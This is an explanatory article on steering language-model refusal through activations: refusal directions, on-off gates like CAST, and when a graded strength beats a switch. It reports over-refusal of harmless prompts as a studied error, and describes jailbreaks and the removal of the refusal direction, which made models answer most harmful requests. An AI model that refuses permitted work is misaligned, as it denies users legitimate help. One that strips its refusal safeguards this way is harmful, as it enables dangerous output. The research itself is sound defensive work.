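# Graded refusal steering: setting the steering strength from a probe score instead of an on-off switch

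## What is refusal steering, and how does an on-off gate control it?

Refusal steering is a way of making a language model decline a request by changing the numbers it computes as it runs, while leaving its weights unchanged. Developers already train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, but models still answer some harmful requests, especially when a user wraps them in a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the refusal), and refuse some harmless ones because they contain alarming words. Steering can help correct these errors without new training. At a chosen point in the computation, the software running the model adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, which makes the model more likely to refuse.

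The simplest schemes add the same amount of the steering vector for every prompt. On-off gating computes a score for each prompt and adds the vector at a fixed strength if the score passes a threshold. Otherwise, it adds nothing. Graded steering uses a score to set the strength for each prompt, as *AdaSteer* (2025) does.

### Activations and the refusal direction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a vector of numbers for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta often used in steering experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer takes the vectors and adds its own result to them, so the vector at layer 20 is a running total of what the earlier layers added. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. After the last layer,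 the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations: prompts that have the property lie further along the direction than prompts that lack it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a direction for refusal in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. At every layer they recorded the activations at the few token positions that follow the instruction, where the chat format closes the user's turn and opens the model's. Then they averaged the activations over the harmful prompts, averaged them over the harmless prompts, and subtracted one from the other. The recipe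 goes by the name difference-in-means:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

The vector r has a direction, along which the two averages differ, and a length, which is the distance between them.

This gives one candidate vector for each layer and token position, and most are poor. To choose one, Arditi and colleagues used 32 more prompts of each kind and a quick proxy for refusal, the log-odds that the model's next token is one that usually starts its refusals (the "I" in "I cannot"). They picked the candidate whose removal from the activations lowered these log-odds most on harmful prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector had to make refusal more likely than not on harmless prompts. Removing it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. It also had to come from the first 80% of layers,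 because a vector taken close to the output might simply make the model write "I". For Llama 3 8B, they selected a vector from layer 12.

Adding r at that one layer, at all token positions, made the models refuse everyday requests from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Erasing the direction made the models answer harmful requests that they had refused before. Because the intervention works both ways, the direction helps cause refusal rather than only correlating with it. Arditi and colleagues still call their result an existence proof and leave open what the direction stands for, which could be "harm" or "danger". Their method can't separate these from refusal, because the prompts a well-trained model refuses are also the harmful ones. *AlphaSteer* (2025) instead sorts the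 prompts by the model's behaviour, and subtracts the mean over prompts the model answered from the mean over prompts it refused.

Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026) reviews findings that many directions, forming a cone, can each mediate refusal, and that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), even five directions together failed to capture refusal in general contexts beyond safety. The most useful result for choosing steering strength is in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where 11 kinds of refusal had distinct directions, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing (refusing requests that the model should answer). A better vector may help, but it doesn't remove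 the need to choose a steering strength.

### Adding the vector: a small example

With h for the activation, v for the steering vector and λ for the coefficient, or strength, steering is one line:

h′ = h + λv

If a toy model's activations have two numbers each, and they average (4, 4) on harmful prompts and (1, 0) on harmless ones, then difference-in-means gives v = (4, 4) − (1, 0) = (3, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8).

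A new prompt's position along this direction, called its projection, is the dot product of (0.6, 0.8) with the prompt's activation minus an origin. With the harmless average as origin, harmless prompts have projections around 0 and harmful ones around 5, so the natural threshold is 2.5. A prompt with activation (2, 2) has projection 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and one with activation (3, 2) has projection 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. A gate at 2.5 steers only the second. With λ = 1, steering moves its activation to (3, 2) + (3, 4) = (6, 6), which has projection 7.8, an increase of 5. For any prompt, adding λv increases the projection by 5λ and leaves the part of the activation at right angles to v unchanged.

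A linear probe does nearly the same arithmetic. It is a small classifier that learns its direction from labelled activations instead of taking a difference of averages, and it usually adds an offset and converts the total into a probability. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) uses a linear probe as its detector and needs one dot product per prompt to run it. The probe's training set contains harmful and benign prompts, both on their own and inside jailbreak templates. Without the benign prompts in templates, the probe could learn to detect the template instead of whether the request is harmful.

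### Why one strength does not suit every prompt

Suppose the toy model refuses whenever the projection reaches 4. Each prompt it would otherwise answer then has a flip point, the smallest coefficient that turns the answer into a refusal. Five invented prompts show the difficulty:

| Prompt | Projection | Flip point | At λ = 0.3 | At λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 5 | none needed | refused | refused |
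| Harmful request in mild words | 3 | 0.2 | refused | refused |
| Harmless request in alarming words | 2 | 0.4 | answered | refused |
| Harmful request in a jailbreak | 0.5 | 0.7 | answered | refused |
| Ordinary harmless question | 0 | 0.8 | answered | answered |

The weaker setting lets the jailbreak through. The stronger one refuses it but also refuses the harmless request that uses alarming words. No value of λ gets all five prompts right, because adding the same vector to every prompt effectively lowers the refusal threshold from 4 to 4 − 5λ without changing the prompts' order. The jailbreak's low position is plausible. Arditi and colleagues tested only one adversarial suffix (a machine-optimised string that defeats refusal) on one model, Qwen 1.8B, but appending it to harmful prompts reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless prompts.

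Real models don't follow the toy model's straight lines exactly, but measurements show the same trade-off. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected harmful prompts that particular models had answered. For each one, they generated harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and harmless neighbours that share its structure or its alarming words. They then steered with one fixed strength, tuned on held-out prompts. Averaged over four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, refusal of the harmful set rose from 30.4% to 90.2%, while the share of harmless neighbours that got an answer fell from 98.4% to 51.5%. The same models lost between 6 and 22 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. With the same method, the much larger Llama 4 Scout refused too little. It still answered 94.5% of harmless neighbours but refused only 62.5% of the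 harmful prompts.

A value of λ tuned on one model is also of little use for another. Canesse and colleagues settled on strengths of 0.25 for Mistral 7B, 0.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, 2.22 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 550 for Gemma 3 4B, presumably because activations differ so much in size between models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found that the same kind of intervention raised refusal sharply in Llama models, moderately in Qwen and only a little in Gemma. So researchers generally sweep over layers and coefficients on a validation set and keep the best pair, as *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* describes.

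### Conditional Activation Steering

An on-off gate tries to avoid the trade-off by using a second piece of information. In the toy example, a gate that used the refusal projection as its score would still miss the jailbreak at 0.5, so the score has to come from something the jailbreak has not suppressed. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses two vectors, one to cause refusal and one to determine when to apply it. This method, CAST, has become the standard on-off baseline.

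To find the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues combined 100 harmless Alpaca instructions with 100 pairs of typical response openings, one refusing ("Sorry I can't") and one complying ("Sure! Let me"). This gave 10,000 pairs of texts, each pair sharing an instruction but differing in behaviour. They averaged the activations over the tokens of the opening, centred the data on its overall mean, and ran principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data varies most. The first component at each layer is that layer's refusal vector.

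The condition vector is computed the same way, but from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts across 45 categories of harm, each paired with a random Alpaca instruction. Activations are averaged over all the tokens of the prompt. Unlike the refusal vector, which represents a kind of reply, the condition vector represents a kind of request.

When a new prompt arrives, CAST compares its activation h at one layer with the condition vector c. The full rule, with α for the strength and f for the gate, is

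h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

Here proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, and sim is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c equals |c·h| / (|c||h|), the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. (In practice, Lee and colleagues apply a tanh function to the projection, which changes the value somewhat.) The step function f is 1 if the score lies on the trigger side of a threshold θ and 0 otherwise.

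Harmful prompts don't necessarily score higher than harmless ones. The condition vector is computed from centred activations but the score from a raw one, and Lee and colleagues note that different layers may represent the same condition in different directions. In Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, the gate opens when the score at layer 7 is below 0.048. In Qwen 1.5 1.8B, it opens when the score at layer 8 is above 0.031. Useful thresholds also differed between models, lying between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro and between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr, a fine-tuned Mistral model.

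CAST checks the prompt once, while the model processes it. If the gate opens, the software adds the refusal vector on every later pass, and so to every token of the reply. If the gate doesn't open, it stays shut for the whole reply, whatever the model writes. The reimplementation in *C-ΔΘ* (2026) keeps the single check to save computation. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* gives another reason to check only once. Tokens generated after a flagged prompt also score as harmful, so a gate that ran on each token would keep triggering itself and pull every reply towards refusal.

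Fitting the gate means choosing the layer, the threshold and the direction of the inequality together. Lee and colleagues do this with a grid search over the first half of the model's layers. They run all the training prompts through the model once, store the scores at each candidate layer, then try every combination and keep the one with the highest F1, a measure that balances precision (the share of steered prompts that are harmful) against recall (the share of harmful prompts that get steered). Each trial is fast because it only compares stored numbers. Canesse and colleagues, who refitted CAST for their own tests, stepped the threshold from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.001. On a 32-layer model, with the layers they allowed and both directions of the inequality, this gives over 20,000 combinations.

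The search fits the gate as a detector of harmful prompts, without using the model's replies. Lee and colleagues set the strength α separately, by hand. A wrongly flagged prompt counts the same in the search whether steering at full strength would easily make the model refuse it or would hardly affect the reply.

The results on their test set are strong. These are refusal rates in percent, on 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones:

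| Model | Harmful: unsteered / always on / gated | Harmless: unsteered / always on / gated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 100.0 / 90.7 | 0.0 / 96.4 / 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 / 77.1 / 69.8 | 0.6 / 46.0 / 1.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 / 93.3 / 86.2 | 5.2 / 89.6 / 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 / 99.3 / 88.2 | 0.2 / 94.8 / 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 / 98.0 / 83.3 | 1.0 / 91.8 / 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 84.4 / 86.7 | 3.0 / 80.6 / 3.2 |
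| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 / 99.1 / 83.3 | 2.4 / 98.6 / 3.0 |

On six of the seven models, the gate lowers refusal of harmful prompts by 7 to 16 points compared with constant steering, but it also removes nearly all the over-refusal. The test is an easy one, though. The harmful test prompts come from Sorry-Bench, a public set of unsafe requests, and the condition vector was trained on machine-written variations of Sorry-Bench requests. The harmless prompts are Alpaca instructions, such as one to name two countries that use the euro, and few of them would fall near the threshold.

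Gates fitted on other data look weaker. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) refitted CAST on three models in a study of toxic output and reached F1 scores of 70% to 73%. On a balanced set, a gate that always fires has an F1 of 67%, from perfect recall and 50% precision. In the same study, the trigger often prevented any steering.

### Two prompts either side of the threshold

Two harmless prompts sent to Hermes 2 Pro might score 0.047 and 0.049. The difference is about 2% of the range in which that model's useful thresholds fall, and a change of wording could plausibly account for it. The prompt at 0.049 would get no steering, while the prompt at 0.047 would get the refusal vector at strength 1.7, at nine layers, for every token of the reply. In the table, this model refused 91.8% of harmless prompts with always-on steering and 1.0% with no steering. If those averages held near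 the threshold, a score 0.002 lower would raise the chance of refusal from about 1% to about 90%.

If two harmful prompts have these same scores, the one at 0.047 is almost certainly refused. The one at 0.049 is not steered, so the outcome depends on the model's own training, and Hermes 2 Pro refuses about one harmful prompt in five by default. A prompt at 0.001, far inside the trigger zone, is steered exactly as strongly as the one at 0.047.

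Lee and colleagues show that an operator can loosen or tighten the guardrail by changing θ, but this only changes which prompts fall near the abrupt switch between off and on. They note that more complex functions could replace the step function, but they didn't try any.

### What the tests measure

Tests of refusal steering measure how often the steered model refuses harmful prompts, how often it answers harmless ones, and how much general ability it keeps, usually on a benchmark such as MMLU. The general ability score is a poor guide to how often the model answers harmless prompts. When Canesse and colleagues applied CAST to Llama 3.1 8B, its MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points, but the share of harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that it answered fell by 26.3 points.

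Measuring over-refusal requires harmless prompts that look alarming, and several public sets supply them. *XSTest* (2023) collects safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones, and traces the refusals to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to certain words. For example, the original Llama 2 dismissed a question about how to blow up a balloon as not meaningful. On OKTest, from *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024), seven models refused an average of 31.6% of the questions, ranging from 7.3% for Mistral 7B to 57.0% for Llama 2 13B. None of them refused anything on two ordinary question sets. *OR-Bench* (2024) generates such prompts automatically and at scale. It defines over-refusal as declining when a safe and plausible answer exists, as when a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

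Scoring the replies is also error-prone. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a safety classifier misses over-refusals, because a polite refusal is safe text. Matching stock phrases such as "I cannot" works better for over-refusal, but a broad phrase list can count good answers as refusals. Lee and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if a classifier flagged it or if it contained any of a list of terms that included "harm", "illegal" and "consequences", which a good answer to a borderline question might well use. Canesse and colleagues used WildGuard, a classifier that labels refusals directly, and found that it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92.6% of 202 replies.

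## When could a graded strength do better than a switch?

As the steering coefficient rises from zero, a model might hedge more and more, or it might keep answering up to some strength and then refuse. Intermediate coefficients are useful mainly in the first case. Published measurements mostly show prompts flipping from answer to refusal, with the text breaking down at higher strengths. If that is right, a simple expected-loss calculation favours a switch, and a graded strength does better only under particular conditions.

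### How refusal responds to the coefficient

The simplest account treats the probability of a behaviour as a linear probe would, as a logistic function of the activation's dot product with a direction. Steering along that direction raises the dot product equally for every prompt. Each extra unit of coefficient therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds of the behaviour, the logarithm of the chance that it occurs divided by the chance that it doesn't. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combine this with the effect of examples in the prompt:

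log-odds = aλ + b + γN^(1−α)

Here a is the effect of one unit of steering and b is the model's tendency toward the behaviour without steering. N is the number of examples in the prompt that display the behaviour, and γ and α are fitted constants that make each further example count for less. Without examples, the probability of the behaviour follows an S-shaped curve in the steering strength λ. If a = 4 and b = −2, the probability is 12% with no steering, 50% at λ = 0.5 and 88% at λ = 1. The flip point, where the probability is 50%, is at λ = −b/a, so a prompt with a lower b needs stronger steering to reach it.

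The main test used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and five sets of 1,000 questions. Each question quotes a statement and asks whether the model would say it. The answer that matches a given persona, such as a psychopath, is "Yes" for some questions and "No" for others. The fitted curves predicted the average probability of a matching answer at steering strengths left out of the fit, with a correlation of 0.98. They held only for coefficients from −3 to 3 with three of the personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 with the other two.

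This is weaker evidence about refusal than the correlation suggests. A yes-or-no question doesn't allow a hedged or garbled reply. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over many questions, and those averages would form a smooth curve even if the answer to each question flipped abruptly at a different coefficient.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, study how steering fails at large coefficients, using a simplified language model that they can solve exactly. They define a concept as a set of tokens. As the coefficient rises, the concept's total probability rises along an S-shaped curve, but the probabilities of most of its individual tokens rise, peak and then fall. Only the few tokens most strongly tied to the steering vector keep rising, until they take nearly all the probability. There is therefore a usable range of coefficients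 that make the concept more likely while leaving many words probable, and beyond it the text collapses onto a few tokens. The peaks occur at different strengths for different prompts, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues take as a reason to choose the strength prompt by prompt.

The paper also derives how fast steering harms the model in general, measured by the increase in cross-entropy, the model's average error in predicting ordinary text. Near zero, the increase grows with the square of the coefficient λ, so a very small push does almost no damage and doubling it quadruples the damage. At large coefficients the growth stops, because a transformer rescales its activations to a standard size before producing output. Once λv is much larger than the original activation, the prompt hardly affects the result. In the toy model from the previous section, steering the activation (2, 2) with λ = 100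 gives (302, 402), which points almost exactly along v = (3, 4).

Experiments on eleven language models broadly matched this. How often the steered concept appeared in the replies mostly followed the S-shaped curve, and cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text formed a U around zero steering strength for every model. The twelve concepts tested included evil, joy and medicine, but not refusal.

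Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements for refusal itself in *Genesis Steering*. They steered two chat models built on the same Llama 3.1 8B base, Tülu 3 8B (which has public training data) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both already refuse most plain harmful requests, so harmless prompts show more clearly what added refusal does. The vectors are differences of means scaled to length 1, added at layer 16 to the last prompt token and every generated token. The coefficient, which they call the dose, therefore measures how far steering moves the activation, and one unit of dose is a step of 1.36 in Tülu and 1.14 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table gives results for Tülu with a vector built from seven pooled safety datasets. Each cell shows the percentage of 100 prompts that Tülu refused, then the percentage of replies that degenerated, typically into a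 loop of repeated text.

| Dose | XSTest (harmless, alarming) | OR-Bench (harmless, alarming) | Alpaca (ordinary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 / – | 46 / – | 1 / – |
| 2 | 55 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 3 / 1 |
| 4 | 97 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 40 / 0 |
| 6 | 100 / 23 | 100 / 1 | 99 / 9 |
| 8 | 99 / 76 | 100 / 84 | 95 / 81 |

The two percentages overlap, because a reply can refuse and then repeat itself. Between doses of 2 and 6, the model went from almost never refusing ordinary Alpaca instructions to almost always refusing them. With a random direction of the same length, the refusal rate stayed at 1% at every dose, so the length of the steering vector does not explain the change.

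These figures don't fit a straight line in log-odds very well. On Alpaca, the log-odds of refusal rose by about 1.1 from dose 0 to 2, by 3.1 from 2 to 4 and by 5.0 from 4 to 6. With 100 prompts, the values near 0% and 100% are imprecise, but the increases also grow with dose on XSTest. In this model, refusal seems to respond more sharply than the belief-dynamics curve predicts.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct flipped at slightly higher doses than Tülu. Among the prompts that each model initially answered, its median flip point was 2 on OR-Bench, 4 on XSTest and 6 on Alpaca, compared with 1, 3 and 5 for Tülu. When doses are converted into actual distance, the Alpaca medians are nearly the same, about 6.8 in both models. Subtracting the vector has the opposite effect. With one vector computed from a random sample of the safety data, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct complied with 11% of harmful HarmBench requests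 unsteered and with 27%, 44%, 69% and 87% at doses of −2, −4, −6 and −8. At −12, compliance fell to 54%, and 96% of the replies were degenerate.

Some steering methods have hardly any intermediate range. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, studied how well models follow instructions such as formatting rules, rather than refusal. They multiplied the "keys" of the instruction's tokens, the vectors that determine how much attention later tokens pay to them, by a scaling factor. The share of output tokens that this changed stopped growing at a factor of around 100, and accuracy stayed stable from 10 to 100,000, so in practice the factor worked as a switch. Kang and Kim concluded that it was no use for fine control and instead varied the number of steered layers, halving it whenever the unsteered model gave the steered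 token too low a probability. The coefficient on an added refusal vector does have an intermediate range, as the Tülu figures show, but anyone grading another quantity needs to check first that it has one too.

### What an intermediate strength produces

An intermediate refusal rate could mean that each reply refuses in part, that some replies are garbled, or that the model answers some of the time and refuses the rest of the time. Garbled text explains very little of Tülu's intermediate rates. At doses 2 and 4, where refusal rates on XSTest and Alpaca were intermediate, at most 1% of replies were degenerate and none were off-topic. Looping appeared at doses where nearly every reply was already a refusal.

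Bodin and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, so the same prompt at the same dose always gets the same reply. The 55% refusal rate on XSTest at dose 2 therefore means that 55 of the prompts always get a refusal at that dose and 45 always get an answer. Of the 84 prompts that Tülu answered unsteered, about 39 had a flip point at or below 2. Most deployed chat models sample their tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a prompt near its flip point could well be refused on one attempt and answered on the next, as the S-shaped curve describes.

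The evidence on partial refusals is less clear. A second language model, Gemma 2 27B, sorted every reply into refusal, compliance, off-topic text or gibberish. The average probability of its chosen label was 0.99, and only 3% of replies fell below 0.9, which suggests few ambiguous cases. But its instructions counted a partly fulfilled request as compliance and a moralising or deflecting reply as refusal, and it saw only the first 256 tokens. Some replies may also decline without saying so outright. Across 28,400 replies to XSTest and OR-Bench prompts, Gemma counted 46.3% as refusals, while a search for explicit phrases such as "I cannot help" found 34.4%. Nobody has shown that these softer replies become more common at intermediate strengths.

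### Why a switch is the natural default

If every reply is either an answer or a refusal, choosing a steering strength amounts to choosing a probability of refusal. The argument below applies textbook decision theory to that choice. It uses invented loss values and is not a published result.

Let p be the probability that a prompt is harmful and R the chance that the model refuses it. Answering a harmful prompt costs C_h and refusing a harmless one costs C_b. Correct replies cost nothing. The expected loss, the average cost over many such prompts, is

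L = p·C_h·(1−R) + (1−p)·C_b·R

Collecting the terms in R gives

L = p·C_h + R·[(1−p)·C_b − p·C_h]

This is a straight line in R, so its lowest point lies at one end. If the bracket is negative, refusing always is best, and if it is positive, answering always is best. The bracket changes sign at

p* = C_b / (C_b + C_h)

If answering a harmful prompt is nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one, C_h = 9 and C_b = 1, and p* = 0.1. These are the losses at three values of p:

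| Probability of harm | Always answer | Refuse half the time | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 2.70 | 1.70 | 0.70 |

Refusing a prompt half the time is never better than the better of always refusing it and always answering it. Uncertainty about whether a prompt is harmful is therefore not in itself a reason to steer at medium strength. It matters only for choosing the probe score above which the model is steered to refuse, and that threshold should be low when harmful answers would do serious damage.

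The calculation also makes the abrupt jump at a gate's threshold less worrying, because answering and refusing have almost the same expected loss near p*. The difference is (C_h + C_b) times the distance between p and p*, so at p = 0.11 the wrong decision adds 0.1 to the expected loss. The gate does need a score that tracks the probability of harm and a threshold at p*. CAST chooses its threshold by F1, which ignores how bad each kind of error is.

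Even on these assumptions, an on-off gate falls slightly short of the best switch. Below p* the ideal is R = 0, but with the gate off, the model still refuses some prompts on its own. Tülu refuses 46% of OR-Bench prompts without steering. Lowering R below the unsteered rate would take a negative steering coefficient.

The argument for a switch can fail, making a graded strength worthwhile, if partial answers have value of their own, if harmful and harmless prompts respond differently to the same coefficient, if steering damages the text more as the strength grows, or if prompts differ in their flip points.

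### When partial answers have value

A model might respond to a request about lock-picking by explaining how locks work, without giving the steps for opening one. Suppose the loss from this partial answer is 0.2 C_h if the user meant harm and 0.3 C_b if not. With the same values of C_h and C_b as before, its expected loss is 0.3 + 1.5p. This is lower than the loss from a full answer when p is above 0.04 and lower than the loss from a refusal when p is below 0.28, so a partial answer is the best of the three between those values. At p = 0.1, its expected loss is 0.45, half that of a full answer or a refusal.

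A coin-flip between answering and refusing would still have an expected loss of 0.90 at p = 0.1, so the gain depends on steering producing individual replies that are partial. The judge's labels for Tülu and Llama give little sign that adding a refusal vector produces such replies, but a different vector, or training the model to give them, might work.

### When harmful and harmless prompts respond differently

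The straight line assumed that, at a given strength, a prompt's chance of refusal is the same whether or not it is harmful. In practice a probe may give two prompts the same score although the refusal vector moves one of them more easily. The loss then depends on two curves, R_h(λ) for the harmful prompts and R_b(λ) for the harmless ones:

L = p·C_h·(1−R_h(λ)) + (1−p)·C_b·R_b(λ)

Suppose both curves are S-shaped with the same steepness (a = 20 in the log-odds formula), but harmful prompts flip to refusal at λ = 0.3 on average and harmless ones at 0.6. At λ = 0.45 the model refuses 95% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones. With p = 0.1 and the costs above, the expected loss is 0.09, a tenth of the loss from always answering or always refusing.

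The best strength now changes smoothly with p. It is about 0.38 at p = 0.01, 0.45 at p = 0.1 and 0.51 at p = 0.5. Approximately,

λ* = (f_h + f_b)/2 + (1/2a)·ln[p·C_h / ((1−p)·C_b)]

where f_h and f_b are the two average flip points. This is a graded mapping, with strength rising in proportion to the log-odds of harm. The slope is gentle, though. A fifty-fold rise in the probability of harm moves the coefficient by only 0.13, and the sharper the response (the larger a), the less it moves. Keeping λ at 0.45 throughout would raise the loss at p = 0.5 from 0.14 to 0.24, still well below the 0.5 that always refusing would cost.

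If the order is reversed, so that harmless prompts flip at 0.3 and harmful ones at 0.6, the model refuses 95% of the harmless prompts and 5% of the harmful ones at the same λ of 0.45. At p = 0.1 the loss is then 1.71, nearly twice the loss with either no steering or strong steering, so a switch between those two is the better choice.

Among prompts with the same probe score, harmful ones probably need less steering than harmless ones to be refused in some cases, and more in others. The fixed-strength results of Canesse and colleagues suggest the first, favourable order, since steering raised refusal more on harmful prompts than on similar harmless ones. At p = 0.1, with a loss of 9 for answering a harmful prompt and 1 for refusing a harmless one, their refusal rates imply that steering lowers the expected loss from 0.64 to 0.52, compared with 0.90 for refusing everything. However, these rates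 are averages over whole test sets, not over prompts with the same probe score. The unfavourable order is most likely to arise with jailbreaks. In the toy model, the jailbreak needed stronger steering than the harmless request phrased in alarming words.

Bodin and colleagues found a similar pattern among harmless prompts. The ones that sound dangerous flipped to refusal first, with a median dose in Tülu of 1 on OR-Bench, compared with 5 on Alpaca. A graded scheme most needs to spare these dangerous-sounding prompts, but they are also the easiest to push into refusal.

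### Flip points and damage: a worked example

Differences between flip points matter when stronger steering also damages the reply, because any strength beyond a prompt's flip point then does harm without changing the decision. If strong steering did no damage, one large coefficient would flip every prompt that the gate flagged, and grading would be unnecessary.

Suppose a model answers two prompts by default, but refuses one at λ = 0.1 and the other at λ = 0.2. Each prompt has a 0.3 probability of being harmful, so the expected penalty is 2.7 for answering and 0.7 for refusing. Because cross-entropy grows quadratically near λ = 0, I assume that steering adds damage of 10λ², which is 0.1 for the first prompt and 0.4 for the second. The factor of 10 and the penalties are invented.

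| Strengths used | Loss, flips at 0.1 | Loss, flips at 0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 0.1 for both | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 for both | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Each at its own flip point | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| The two strengths swapped | 1.1 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

Matching the strength to each prompt gives an improvement of 3.5 over no steering. A switch set to the best single strength gives 3.2, so matching adds 0.3.

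Damage also changes which prompts are worth refusing. Steering a prompt with flip point f pays only if the benefit exceeds the damage at f, so with k for the damage factor the threshold becomes

p*(f) = (C_b + k·f²) / (C_b + C_h)

This gives 0.11 for the first prompt and 0.14 for the second. If both had a 0.13 probability of harm, the best policy would be to refuse the first and leave the second unsteered. No fixed-strength gate with a single threshold can do that, because the two prompts have the same score.

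A mapping that depends only on the probability of harm can't do it either. If the rule were λ = 0.5p, both prompts in the table would get 0.15. The model would refuse the first but not the second, for a total loss of 3.85, much worse than the 2.2 from a switch at 0.2. Because each prompt flips abruptly, this graded rule is a switch whose threshold depends on the prompt's flip point. The model refuses the first prompt when p exceeds 0.2 and the second when p exceeds 0.4, and both thresholds are far above the correct ones.

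How much damage a graded strength could avoid depends on the size of k, and the evidence on that is mixed. A dose of 6 was enough to make Tülu refuse at least 99% of each set of harmless prompts, and the share of degenerate replies was 1% on OR-Bench, 9% on Alpaca and 23% on XSTest. A refusal that ends in a loop is still a refusal, so the harm to the user may be small. The damage matters more when a gate turns on steering by mistake for a harmless prompt that the model still answers. Fixed-strength steering also lowered MMLU scores, so looping is not the only form of damage.

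A graded strength would have less to gain with a vector that can make the model refuse almost every prompt at a single strong setting while producing few degenerate replies. Bodin and colleagues built such a vector from Do-Not-Answer, a public set of questions that models should decline. At a dose of 8, it made Tülu refuse at least 99% of each harmless set, with degenerate replies on 1% of XSTest prompts, none of OR-Bench and 7% of Alpaca. At the same dose, the vector built from WildGuardMix, which scored best overall in their tests, produced degenerate replies on 93% to 99% of the same prompts.

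Grading also needs a good estimate of each flip point. In the worked example, swapping the two strengths raises the loss from 1.9 to 3.9. If the estimates are swapped with probability q, the average loss is 1.9 + 2.0q, which exceeds the switch's 2.2 once q is above 0.15. Too little strength is the worse error because it leaves a probably harmful prompt answered, while too much does a little damage. A graded scheme therefore needs a score that predicts how hard a prompt is to flip as well as how likely it is to be harmful. AdaSteer, for example, fits its strengths to flip points measured on sample prompts.

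## Which score should set the strength: harmfulness, refusal or both?

A harm score estimates whether a request is dangerous, while a refusal score estimates whether the model is about to decline it. The two match on most prompts but differ on jailbreaks and on harmless requests that the model refuses, which are the cases steering is meant to correct.

A scheme can increase the steering strength with either how likely a request is to be harmful or how far the model is from refusing it. These two rules can rank the same prompts in nearly opposite orders.

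### Evidence for two separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by comparing two token positions in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B. Arditi and colleagues' method could not separate the two. The last instruction token is the final token of the user's own text, and the last template token is the final marker the chat format adds before the reply.

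Deleting the markers after the user's text lowered the refusal rate on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen 2. Part of the decision to refuse therefore seems to form after the user's text ends.

To find out what each position holds, Zhao and colleagues took the average activation over harmful requests that the model refused, and the average over harmless requests that it answered. They scored any other prompt by which average its activation h resembled more:

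s = cos(h, refused-harmful average) − cos(h, answered-harmless average)

The model's mistakes are the useful test cases, because in them a request's harmfulness doesn't match whether the model refuses it. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model had answered still scored, on average, as harmful, and harmless requests that it had refused scored as harmless. At the last template token, the same prompts scored according to whether the model had refused them.

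The difference of averages at each position gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2 their cosine similarity is about 0.1, so they are close to perpendicular. Adding either one to harmless prompts can cause refusals, at rates of up to 94% for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the refusal direction in Llama 3.

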